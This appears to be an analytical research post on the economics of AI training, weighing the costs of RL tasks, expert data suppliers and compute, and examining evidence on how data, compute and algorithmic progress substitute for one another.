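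3. They assumed 64 attempts per task, which they took to be the group size in the training of DeepSeek's R1 model. One task then costs 500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per training run.
4. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400.

The $2,400 was therefore a projection for about August 2026. The figure at the time was 100,000 tokens, for which the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs. This matches their advice that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient.

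Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, so a developer who spends $2,400 of compute on a task shouldn't use a task that cost $100. They expect spending per task to rise in proportion to compute per task. A small model shows what this depends on. Suppose a task costs t to make and c to train on, and its value to the developer is t^θ, where θ measures how much the task improves with money. A budget of B pays for B/(t+c) tasks, so their total value is

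B·t^θ / (t+c)

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best price:

t = θ·c / (1−θ)

The best price is proportional to c, so if compute per task rises fivefold, the developer should spend five times as much on making each task. However, the level depends on θ:

- If θ = 0.5, a task that costs four times as much is worth twice as much. The developer should then pay $2,400 per task, and buying $100 tasks instead gives only about 40% as much value for the same budget.
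- If θ = 0.1, the best price is about $270, and buying $100 tasks loses only 3%.

So the case for very expensive tasks depends on how much quality improves with money, and I know of no measurement of that.

Even if spending on tasks and compute rises together, this won't show that they are complements. Under any CES function, a developer who faces constant prices and has twice the budget buys twice as much of both inputs.

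The compute estimate may also be too high. Grok 4's retail price includes a profit margin, and a developer can't necessarily sell all its spare compute at that price. If the true cost is a third of the retail price and an average attempt takes 100,000 tokens, five training runs cost $160 per task. Epoch AI has found that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but this applies less to RL on the newest and most expensive models.

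### The price forecast against later evidence

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year AI companies would favour quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Five months later, in January 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees still mostly reported prices of $200–2,000 per task. Total spending on environments was also a small fraction of spending on compute.

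Mechanize's own costs are closer to the forecast. Mechanize says a typical task takes one of its engineers about a week, and quality assurance is usually the longest phase. Its job advertisement, *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer*, offers $300,000 a year for an entry-level post, or around $6,000 of pay per task. The company must therefore either charge thousands of dollars for a task or sell the same one to several customers.

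The most recent prices come from China. In November 2026, Huxiu reported 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $140–430, at seven yuan to the dollar) for a recording of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,430) for a recording of a complete piece of work. Unlike an RL task, a recording has no grader, so these prices are only a loose check.

The forecast thus seems right about the top of the market, but I've seen no evidence that the typical task now costs several thousand dollars. The predicted shift towards quality has more support. Huxiu reports that Chinese AI companies now test whether purchased data improves their models, and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess.

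### More attempts and generated tasks

If good tasks are scarce, a developer can spend more compute on the tasks it has. Kourabi and Patel note that harder tasks generally get more attempts during training. Taking Mechanize's figure of $480 for 64 attempts as a rough guide, each group of 64 that contains at least one success costs about $660 at a pass rate of 2% and about $7,700 at 0.1%. The difference would buy several tasks of a more suitable difficulty. More attempts also stop helping when the pass rate is so high that the model has little left to learn from the task.

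Another option is to use compute to make new tasks. This works best in software, where existing projects come with tests that can serve as graders. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, starts from about 450,000 proposed changes to public projects. After some filtering, a language model works out how to install each project, and a program runs the project's tests with and without the change. A candidate becomes a task only if at least one test fails without the change, every failing test passes with it, and nothing else breaks. Fewer than 5% of the proposed changes (21,336) become tasks.

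A second method, SWE-smith, avoids this low yield by adding bugs to working code and keeping those that make a test fail, so it can produce many tasks from each project. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub to train its V3.2 model, so generated tasks are used in serious training runs.

However, both methods need real code with good tests. Extra compute can produce more training material from that code but can't replace it, and AI developers are running short of code they haven't already trained on. Kourabi and Patel believe companies are buying failed startups partly for their private code. Huxiu describes a Chinese supplier that looks for bankrupt firms that once had about 100 employees, because their emails and records show how a business worked.

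Outside software there is often no ready-made test, so suppliers ask experts to break a good answer into separate criteria. Some tasks need more than 100. Language models can write these criteria too, but according to Kourabi and Patel, AI companies still mostly use human ones. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* argues that RL uses up tasks too quickly for people to write them all by hand. That is a good reason to generate tasks, but it doesn't show that they are as useful as handwritten ones.

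Returns diminish as new tasks come to resemble old ones. Huxiu reports that a buyer may turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by varying them. The variants cover the same skills, so they increase quantity more than coverage. Erdil and colleagues also warn that procedurally generated tasks are less diverse and give weaker training signals. Mathematics tasks are among the easiest to make, but one founder told Barber and Denain that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities.

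### Synthetic examples and repeated text

Compute can also produce demonstrations. A model attempts a task repeatedly, a grader identifies a success, and the developer trains directly on that attempt. Barber and Denain's interviewees already use environments this way. One advantage is that a single good attempt is enough, while RL needs attempts with different scores.

If each attempt costs $7.50 and the model succeeds with probability p, a successful synthetic example costs $7.50/p on average. That is cheaper than a recorded piece of work in China, which costs $1,430, as long as the model succeeds more than about once in 190 attempts. This comparison is very rough, because an attempt that satisfies a grader may still be worse than an expert's work. But it shows that human demonstrations are hardest to replace on tasks where the model almost never succeeds, since the cost of a synthetic example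 rises without limit as p approaches zero.

A stronger model can supply examples for a weaker one, but the developer of the strongest model can't rely on this. Rewriting existing text presents known facts in new forms, but new facts have to come from outside the model, for example from an experiment or a grader.

Suppliers of expert data also use AI heavily. Dagher reports that Mercor, one of the largest, spends more on tokens than on its employees. Mercor hires most of its experts as contractors rather than employees, so this doesn't show that compute has replaced experts.

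In pretraining, the simplest way to stretch scarce text is to train on it several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes are almost as good as the same amount of new text, and that the value of further passes eventually falls to nothing. If four passes count as four times the text, Hoffmann's law implies that a developer can increase compute about 13-fold before the shortage starts to matter. Most of the compute added after that is wasted. Reusing RL tasks also has limits. Tan and colleagues found that their model overfitted to problems it had seen too often.

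### Estimated and assumed elasticities

The most direct attempt to measure how data and compute substitute comes from image recognition. Li and colleagues took a model that had learned to recognise 500 kinds of object and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on new ones. They varied the number of classes the model had to tell apart from 2 to 500, the number of images per class from 13 to 1,300, and the model's size from about 7,000 to 88 million parameters. This gave 80 settings and 4,000 observations. They fitted a law with separate terms for data, training steps and model size, and calculated the elasticity of substitution, σ, for each pair of inputs:

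| Classes | Data and training steps | Data and model size | Training steps and model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Training for more steps on a fixed set of images repeats those images. The first column therefore shows how well repetition substitutes for new data, and it suggests that repetition is a worse substitute for more complex tasks.

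The experiment couldn't have found that the inputs were good substitutes, because an additive law of this kind makes them complements by assumption and leaves only the degree to be estimated. The size of the trend is also uncertain. Applying the standard two-input definition of σ to the fitted law lowers the elasticity between data and training steps from 0.98 to about 0.88 for 2 classes but leaves it at 0.69 for 500 classes, so the trend is still present but weaker.

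They also interpret 0.98 to mean that 1% more data makes up for 1% fewer training steps, but σ describes how fast that exchange rate changes, not the rate itself. Their estimates of marginal effects imply that making up for 1% fewer steps takes about 2.3% more data with 2 classes and nearly 20% more with 500. Those estimates are for 100,000 images, so data was already fairly plentiful.

Zhang and Zhang assume a σ of 0.83 for compute and data. They defend this by arguing that σ must be less than 1 because, with data fixed, even unlimited compute can't push a model's loss below a certain floor. This is a reasonable argument for complementarity, but it doesn't show that σ is 0.83. In the scaling law they use, compute and data have the same exponent φ, which makes σ equal to 1/(1+φ). A σ of 0.83 therefore implies an exponent of 0.2, which is lower than either of Hoffmann's.

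The differences between these values matter when one input grows much more than the other. If compute rises 100-fold while data stays fixed, a CES function with equal weights gives 7.0 times the output at σ = 0.88, 6.0 times at 0.83 and 3.6 times at 0.69. None of the three values comes from an experiment with RL environments, so we have no estimate of σ for RL tasks and compute, though we do have a good explanation of why they are complements.

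## How large an input is paid human expertise?

Without an estimate of σ for expert work and compute, the next best evidence is what developers pay for each. Under some assumptions, an input's share of total cost shows how much it adds to output. Published figures imply that experts' share is between 5% and 75%. The range is wide mainly because analysts compare the cost of expert work with very different amounts of compute.

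### From image labels to professional work

Scale AI, once the largest supplier of labelled data, earned most of its early revenue from companies working on self-driving cars, such as Uber, Tesla and Waymo, according to Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*. Labelling a street scene requires care, but workers need little training to do it.

Chatbots created demand for a different kind of judgement. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which contractors rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot is rewarded for answers with high predicted ratings. As chatbots improved, the raters needed to know more. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, gives the example of medical advice, which only someone with medical training can judge. Scale supplied many of these ratings. Its main rival was Surge AI, whose founder,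 Edwin Chen, had been dismayed in earlier jobs at Google, Twitter and Facebook by mislabelled data from low-paying vendors.

Professionals now also write the training material. They solve problems as demonstrations, set tasks, and write grading criteria, known as rubrics. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* describes how suppliers hire experts in medicine, law and software engineering. Building an environment is mostly engineering, but one founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more for writing good tasks than knowledge of machine learning.

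At some suppliers, AI has taken over part of the routine work. Snorkel AI works with tens of thousands of experts, who design scenarios and grading standards while AI models do much of the quality control, according to 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026). Snorkel mainly sells finished datasets rather than experts' hours.

### What the suppliers earn

The best recent figures are for Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruitment tool. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. That figure comes from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly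 $410 million for the six months.

Figures for other suppliers are less complete. Dataconomy puts Surge's revenue at $1.2 billion, probably for 2024. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, while a Bloomberg report put it at about $870 million. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) covers the growth of a newer company that sells real business records for training AI agents. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above revenue over the past twelve months.

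| Supplier | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 |
| Mercor | Over $2 billion a year | Run rate, June 2026 |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million a year | Run rate, September 2026 |
| OOAK | Over $100 million a year | Run rate, December 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | Probably 2024 |
| Scale AI | $870 million to over $1.4 billion | 2024 |

Investors in training data companies expect much more growth, so valuations are a poor guide to how much expert work goes into today's models. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Snorkel raised $350 million at $3.5 billion in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Both valuations are about ten times the company's run rate. A Chinese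 counterpart to Surge reached a $1 billion valuation on only $30 million of orders (Osawa, *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*).

Supplier revenue is also an imprecise measure of how much paid expertise goes into AI models. It includes the supplier's margin and sales to customers other than AI developers, and Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It also leaves out experts whom developers employ directly. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house, which reduces suppliers' revenue but not the amount of expertise used. Palazzolo doubts that the suppliers' boom will last, because they have little protection from competitors, but developers could drop all of today's suppliers and still need as many experts.

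### What developers spend

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026. The companies differ in size, but the gap is so large that compute is almost certainly the larger cost.

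Anthropic may have spent far less than the $1 billion it discussed. Wing VC, an investment firm, estimates that Anthropic paid suppliers of coding and computer-use environments tens of millions of dollars a year. Barber and Denain heard that contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. At $1 million a quarter, ten contracts would cost $40 million a year, and it would take 250 to reach $1 billion. So the lower estimate is plausible for the period it covers, and the $1 billion is best treated as an ambition.

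Three accounts of Anthropic's public filing, made in October 2026 before its planned stock-market listing and amended in November, give no figure for spending on data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports a further $9.863 billion for the third quarter, taken from the amendment, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts total operating expenses for that quarter at $17.5 billion. Subtracting compute leaves about $7.6 billion for everything else, including staff and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. This upper limit on data spending is too loose to be useful.

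In the first half of 2026, all foundation-model companies paid Mercor about $560 million, which is 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers, so the ratio to R&D compute would be higher. But Mercor's figure covers purchases by several large developers, which raises the ratio.

Experts are also only part of the cost of data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts AI companies' spending on external data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. It also mentions guesses that about 20% of compute goes into generating data. For OpenAI, 20% of $19 billion would be $3.8 billion, several times the environment budget that Anthropic discussed. If the guesses are right, developers already spend more on generating data with computers than on paying people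 to produce it.

### Can labelling cost three times as much as training?

Zhu and Kang seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total cost of the compute for training top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1-405B. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the compute cost.

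This comparison counts only the compute used in each model's final training run. Developers spend far more on earlier experiments, on generating synthetic data and on models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on final runs. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the stock market.

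The margins of error are wide because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the size of each model's training run, chip prices and how efficiently the chips worked. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. The shares also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

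We can use these shares to convert Zhu and Kang's ratio to the wider measure of compute:

| Compute in the comparison | Labelling cost per dollar of compute |
|---|---|
| Final runs only | $3.10 |
| All R&D compute, if final runs are 22.6% of it | $0.70 |
| All R&D compute, if final runs are 12.3% of it | $0.38 |
| All R&D compute, if final runs are 9.6% of it | $0.30 |

OpenAI's share, in the last row, is the most relevant because frontier developers buy most of the expert data. At that share, labelling can cost three times as much as the final runs and still cost less than a third as much as R&D compute.

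That is still well above the 1 to 19 from Barber and Denain's comparison. The remaining gap comes from what each ratio counts. Zhu and Kang compare the labelling companies' revenue from all their customers with the compute of a limited list of models. Barber and Denain count only environments, and only for one developer. Scale and Surge together earned at most about $2.6 billion in revenue in 2024, if we take the higher figure for Scale and assume that Surge's is for the same year. That is about half of what OpenAI alone spent on R&D compute.

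The compute to include in the comparison depends on the production function. Final runs belong in the capability function, and most other R&D compute belongs in the research function. Zhu and Kang's choice is therefore closer to right for capability than it first appears. But a final run produces one model, while a developer can use the same expert data in several. If five runs of equal cost shared the data, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 0.6.

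Zhu and Kang also give two examples of individual models. MiniMax-M1 cost about $500,000 in training compute and used around 140,000 samples for RL. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model for writing database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 annotated examples, which they estimate would cost about $60,000. They note that the data would still cost more than the compute if their prices were ten times too high.

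However, the MiniMax data would have cost $14 million only if people had labelled all of it. A developer can get samples much more cheaply from another model or from existing collections. Even the full $14 million would be only a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025.

Their estimate of growth is weaker still. They report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, largely because Mercor grew from $1 million to $100 million. But that added only $99 million, which is small compared with the $870 million they quote for Scale, so it can't explain an 88-fold rise in the total. The factor looks like an average of the companies' growth rates, and forecasters shouldn't use it as the growth rate of the market.

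### Hours, skill and wages

To put experts into the capability function, we need a quantity as well as a cost. Let h be hours of work, s the amount of material an expert produces per hour compared with some standard worker, and q the fraction of that material that passes quality checks. The input is then

e = q·s·h

and at an hourly wage of w, each unit costs w/(q·s).

Suppose a generalist earns $80 an hour and produces one unit of work in that time, while a specialist earns $200 and produces four. If all their work is usable, a unit costs $80 from the generalist and $50 from the specialist. If half of the specialist's work is unusable, each usable unit from the specialist costs $100, more than the generalist's $80. A supplier with poor quality control can therefore make expert data expensive even when experts are easy to hire.

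The number of experts registered with a supplier is a poor measure of e. Mercor has a network of more than 5 million. At an illustrative average of $100 an hour, the $410 million it paid its contractors in the first half of 2026 would have bought about 4 million hours of work, equivalent to roughly 4,000 people working full time for those six months.

Multiplying hours by skill also assumes that more hours can make up for less skill, which is false for some tasks. If only a cardiologist can judge an answer, s is zero for everyone else, and cardiologists' time has to enter the function as a separate input.

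### What a cost share reveals

Suppose a developer buys x units of compute at a price of r each and e units of expert work at a price of p. To get the most capability for its money, it should spend until the last dollar on each input adds the same amount, so that MPe/p = MPx/r. Rearranging gives

(p·e)/(r·x) = (MPe·e)/(MPx·x)

The left side is spending on experts divided by spending on compute. The right side is the gain from 1% more expert work divided by the gain from 1% more compute. If experts take 5% of the budget and compute takes 95%, 1% more expert work raises capability as much as 0.053% more compute. Like σ, this result doesn't depend on how we score capability.

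This holds for small changes under any smooth production function. For large changes, the form of the function matters. Under Cobb–Douglas, the shares equal the exponents and never change, so a 5% share means that doubling expert work always raises output as much as about 3.7% more compute would. Experts would then be a minor input however cheap compute became.

If experts and compute are complements, experts' share rises as compute gets cheaper. The Leontief case shows why. Suppose a unit of capability takes $95 of compute and $5 of expert work, in fixed proportions. If the price of compute falls tenfold, the same unit takes $9.50 of compute and still takes $5 of expert work, so the experts' share rises from 5% to 34%. Nothing has happened to the experts or their pay. For a CES function with weight a on compute, the general formula is

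(p·e)/(r·x) = ((1−a)/a)^σ · (p/r)^(1−σ)

The last exponent is positive when σ is below 1 and negative when σ is above 1. Starting from a 5% share, with wages and methods unchanged, the formula gives:

| σ | Experts' share after compute becomes 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 34% |
| 0 (Leontief) | 34% | 84% |

We therefore can't infer from a small share today whether experts will become the main cost of training or a negligible one. We would need to see how the share changes as compute gets cheaper.

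There is no sign yet that spending on experts is rising relative to spending on compute, but the available figures are too incomplete to settle the question. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $19 billion in 2026. For spending on experts to keep pace, it would have to grow from the $2.6 billion that Scale and Surge earned to almost $10 billion across the industry. The 2026 run rates for Mercor, Snorkel and OOAK add up to about $2.5 billion, but there are no comparable figures for Surge or Scale, which make up a large part of the market.

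Even a complete series would be hard to interpret, because methods changed over the same period. The move to RL on professional tasks probably increased the weight on expert work, which would raise the share at any σ. AI tools that help experts work faster lower the price of a unit of expert work, which reduces the share when σ is below 1. When inputs are complements, a small share can mean that an essential input is plentiful.

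The calculation also assumes that developers can buy as much expert work as they want at the going price. If suppliers can't produce more without lowering quality, developers may be willing to pay far more for the next good task than they paid for the last one. The cost share then understates the value of having more experts.

### The case that experts are a binding limit

Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, told the publication Transformer that human expertise heavily limits the work of building RL environments, which his company does for several frontier developers. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Writing the tasks takes skilled red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." He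 warns that scaling up too fast will produce "slop."

The founder who told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find may also be right, since competent accountants are far more common than elite red-teamers. McIntyre, too, sells environments, so has an interest in describing them as hard to make.

Some expertise may be impossible to buy by the hour. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues in the same article that much of what AI needs to learn exists only in people's heads. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, gathering enough data would take months and the first attempt to train on it would fail. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model leaves out data, is more optimistic. He told Transformer, "The market economy will find a way."

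Mercor's accounts give some evidence against a general shortage of experts. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If scarce specialists were the main constraint, we'd expect them to take a growing share of what developers pay. However, Mercor may be getting better at quality control or selling more software, and an average over all its contractors could hide rising pay for a few specialists.

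### The case that better AI matters more

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that paid expert work drives much of AI progress. If each company's spending on having people label or write individual pieces of data were fixed at about $100 million a year, Greenblatt estimates, progress would be less than 25% slower. He gives several reasons:

- Companies spend much more on researchers, and especially on compute for experiments, than on buying data.
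- Research on data is different from buying it. Someone who finds a better way to filter web text improves a whole dataset while reading almost none of it.
- AI is particularly good at speeding up the production of data. Greenblatt thinks RL environments have improved mostly because of better AI and better methods for building them.
- Most labelling takes good general judgement, not more expertise than the model has.
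- Models have kept improving at mathematics and cybersecurity, although Anthropic doesn't seem to hire many specialists in those fields to label data.

The spending figures support the first reason. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because programs can often check answers in mathematics and cybersecurity. Law and medicine offer fewer automatic checks. Mercor maintains that experts remain irreplaceable in fields such as law, though it profits if that is true. Greenblatt also allows that skills may carry over to new fields only if models have been trained on human labels in some others.

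We can compare Greenblatt's 25% limit with the experts' cost share because, under Cobb–Douglas, freezing expert work slows the growth of capability by exactly that share if compute and expert work would otherwise grow at the same rate. A 5% share means 5% slower growth. Even at Zhu and Kang's ratio, spread over all of OpenAI's R&D compute, the share would be about 23%, still under the limit. Algorithms would also keep improving, so overall progress would slow by less.

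If compute and expert work are complements, the slowdown starts at 5% and increases as compute grows faster than expert work. With σ = 0.5, it passes 25% once the ratio of compute to expert work has risen 6.3-fold, which takes less than three years if compute doubles every year. With σ = 0.8, the ratio has to rise about 1,600-fold, which takes more than ten years. Greenblatt's estimate is therefore safe for the near future at either value, but over a longer period it depends on σ, which nobody has measured.

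The answer also depends on whether a fixed budget buys a fixed amount of expert work. If AI tools double an expert's hourly output every year, $100 million buys twice as much usable material each year as the year before, and expert work keeps up with compute. This is the most important part of Greenblatt's argument, and Snorkel's use of AI for quality control shows one way it could happen. The tools help least where a model can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, because an expert still has to check each task.

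## How much of measured algorithmic progress is better data?

Suppliers' invoices cover only part of what developers do to improve their data. Developers also extract text from web pages more cleanly, filter out more junk and mix their sources in better proportions. Nobody records this work as an input to training, so forecasters count its benefits as algorithmic progress.

### Growth accounting and the residual

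Economists have had the same problem since at least 1957, when Robert Solow split the growth of American output into a part explained by more capital and labour and a remainder he attributed to technical change. The remainder, now called the Solow residual, includes the effect of every input the economist failed to measure.

Forecasters calculate software progress in AI the same way. Suppose models improve in a year as much as a fortyfold increase in compute would have improved them under the old methods, while actual training compute grows only fourfold. Software gets the credit for the missing factor of ten. If we write growth rates as logarithms, so that they add up, the residual is g_E − g_C, where g_E is the compute growth that would explain the whole improvement and g_C is the actual compute growth. When data matters too,

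g_E − g_C = g_A + w·g_D

Here g_A is the growth due to better algorithms and g_D is the growth in data. The weight w is the capability gained from 1% more data divided by the capability gained from 1% more compute. A forecaster who knows only the left side can't separate the two terms on the right. Extending the residual into the future assumes that their sum will keep growing, even if the supply of data doesn't.

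The residual itself is hard to measure. In a February 2026 review, Epoch AI found central estimates between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, mostly for pretraining, with error margins stretching from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. There are two main methods:

- One method picks a level of capability and tracks how little compute a model needs to reach it as time passes. With only a few models per level, the answers can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which over a full year would be a 240-million-fold gain.
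- The other method fits a statistical model of compute, capability and time. One such model assumed that all developers have equally good software on any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that errors of this kind could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

Epoch AI's best guess, after counting all training compute, is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, it would have grown about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' architectures don't look different enough to explain such a gain, so Epoch AI suspects that much of it came from better data and from methods that work better at larger scale.

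### Giving data its own term

Beren proposes modeling compute, algorithms and data separately, which amounts to estimating the two terms on the right of the equation individually. Epoch AI says the strongest support for this proposal comes from synthetic data and distillation, which can cut the compute needed for a given capability many times over. But Epoch AI also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

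Herbie Bradley proposed in May 2026 that forecasts should give spending on data its own growth rate, and estimated that it doubles in about half the time compute does. How fast that is depends on what "compute" refers to. Epoch AI finds that the physical compute used in training has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. If data spending doubled every 2.8 months, $1 billion would become $19 billion after one year and $375 billion after two, so growth at that rate could not last long.

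Spending on compute gives a more plausible figure. OpenAI's projected R&D compute bill doubles roughly once a year, so data spending would double every six months. Mercor's recent growth is consistent with a fast rise, though one supplier is weak evidence about the whole market.

While data spending grows this fast, its weight in the accounts, w, also rises. If developers divide their budgets sensibly, w equals spending on data divided by spending on compute. Suppose data starts at 5% of the combined budget and experts' prices stay the same. Quadrupling data spending then adds about 8% a year to measured software progress, which is small compared with a tenfold residual. But the ratio of data spending to compute spending doubles every year, so after a little more than four years the two are equal, w is 1, and data contributes a factor of four a year.

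The effect of a slowdown in data spending therefore depends on when it happens. If data spending slows to the growth rate of compute spending while its share is still 5%, its contribution falls from 8% to 4% a year. If it slows once data and compute spending are equal, its contribution falls from a factor of four to a factor of two. In the second case, measured software progress halves even though researchers are finding better algorithms as fast as before. A forecaster who modeled software progress as a single term would have expected the earlier, faster rate to continue.

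Spending is an imperfect measure of g_D because AI tools can lower the price of a usable task and a shortage of specialists can raise it. Bradley's term also leaves out better filtering of text that developers already have, because such filtering comes mostly from research.

### Patel and Han's experiment

Beren suggested settling the question by training old and new methods on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this for 2019 to 2025. For each year they took one published recipe for building and training a model, and one public text dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in optimisers, activation functions, learning-rate schedules and other details. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later datasets draw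 on the whole web and filter it more cleverly. UltraFineWeb, for example, uses a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han trained models on all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven bodies of text, using 3.16 × 10^18 operations for each, and also trained combinations at other budgets up to 10^19. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

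At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. But efficiency gains multiply, so growth accounting compares their logarithms, which attributes about two-thirds of the progress to data and one-third to models. This still supports the paper's title, but by a smaller margin than 3.24 to 1.

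They also found that the two kinds of improvement barely interact. A linear model that adds an effect for the recipe to an effect for the text explains 88% of the variance in scores.

### Why the two gains don't multiply

If data and models improve efficiency independently, their combined gain should be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But Patel and Han's growth rate for both together implies a much smaller gain.

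| Improvement | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 1.88 | 44 |
| Both, at the joint rate | 1.57 | 15 |

The joint rate is barely above the rate for data alone, which leaves a factor of three unexplained. One possible explanation is that the improvements overlap. For instance, cleaner text and a more stable training method might both limit the harm done by junk documents, so a developer who has one gains less from the other. Gundlach and colleagues found something similar among improvements to models. Combining several of them raised efficiency 7.9-fold, while multiplying their separate gains had predicted a 21.7-fold rise.

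The 88% figure doesn't rule out a large overlap. Suppose scores rise linearly with the logarithm of efficiency, and both kinds of progress are steady from year to year. An overlap big enough to cut the final gain from 44 to 15 would then account for only 3% of the variance across the grid, well below the 12% left unexplained. The share is so small because most of the 49 combinations are far from the corner where both improvements are largest.

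Noise could also explain the difference between 15 and 44. Patel and Han acknowledge that benchmark scores are noisier than loss, and they repeated training runs from different random starting points to reduce the noise. If a tenfold increase in compute added five points to the OLMES score, an error of 2.4 points could turn 15 into 44. And if the joint rate comes from pairing each year's recipe with the same year's text, it uses just seven of the 49 cells.

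The gap could also come from the scoring scale. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test still gets some answers right, so a very weak model may need much more compute before its score rises. If the 2019 model needed three times the compute just to rise above guessing, that threefold increase would count toward both the gain from better data alone and the gain from better models alone. When both improve together, it would count only once, so the combined gain would be 44 divided by 3, or about 15. This would happen even if the effects on the score added up exactly, because additive effects on the score correspond to multiplicative gains in compute only where the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

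The scoring explanation best fits Patel and Han's finding that the effects are nearly additive, but all three explanations could contribute. If the true combined gain is 15-fold, data's share depends on which improvement is counted first. Counting better data first gives it a 12-fold gain, or 92% of the total on a log scale. Counting better models first leaves data a 4-fold gain, or 52%. Data accounts for more than half of the gain in either order, though only slightly more in the second.

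### From small models to large ones

A frontier model trained with 10^26 operations uses ten million times as much compute as the largest runs in the experiment. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less at that scale. A small model has little capacity to spare, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, while a large one may cope with some low-quality text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a large model would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. This is a bigger problem for frontier developers because they train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

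However, the experiment captures almost none of the benefit of newer datasets being larger. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations needs about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText is big enough. A run of 10^23 operations needs nearly 600 billion, so the developer would have to go through OpenWebText 64 times. Dataset size therefore matters more at larger scales, though cleaner data probably helps less, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

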